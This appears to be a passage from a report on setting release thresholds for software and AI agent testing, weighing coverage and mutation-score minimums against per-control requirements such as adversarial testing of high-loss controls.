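Arguelles and colleagues support blocking software releases that fall below a team's coverage standard, because a low percentage guarantees that large parts of a product have no automated tests. They suggest requiring at least 90% coverage for each new change, though they doubt that targets above 90% are worthwhile for whole projects. A rule for new changes stops the tests from getting worse without forcing a team to revisit old code. They also say that teams which take coverage seriously tend to design code that is easier to test. They base this on decades of experience promoting testing, and acknowledge that researchers haven't settled whether coverage alone reduces defects.

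A company can fill in all seven fields, report a catch rate of 20%, and release its agent anyway. If there were also a minimum above 20%, the company would have to hold the release or explain why it went ahead.

The same guidance contains much of the case against thresholds. Engineers may stop once they reach the target, even when more tests would be sensible. Arguelles and colleagues write that pressure to hit a metric "almost never yields the desired outcome". The thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary. According to *Mutation Testing for Industrial Robotic Systems* (2025), researchers typically consider a mutation score above 80% good and above 90% exceptional, but no threshold is universally accepted. The AI-written suites for Python classes averaged at least 84% with every combination of model and prompt, so a minimum of 80% would barely have distinguished between them.

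Requiring a minimum overall percentage of AI controls tested could favor the riskier company. With a 90% minimum, the company that tested 95 controls but not the one for the bank account would pass. The company that tested only 60, including that one, would fail, although its expected loss was about 17 times smaller.

A better minimum would apply to a short list of controls, such as those that guard against a loss of more than $1 million. For example, a company could require that before each release, an adversary has tried to get past each of these controls on the current version, and the tests have caught at least one fault planted in each. Because the requirement applies to every control separately, the company can't make up for a missing test of the bank account with ten tests of duplicate payments. This is an inference from the arithmetic of residual risk, and nobody has shown that such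 a minimum would reduce incidents.

A company might be tempted to estimate a loss at $900,000 to keep a control off the short list, so an outsider should review estimates near the limit. Some emergency changes, such as urgent security fixes, can't wait for a week of test attacks. The company could allow an exception if a named executive signs it, sets a date for the missing test and records the reason in the field for what the company did not test.
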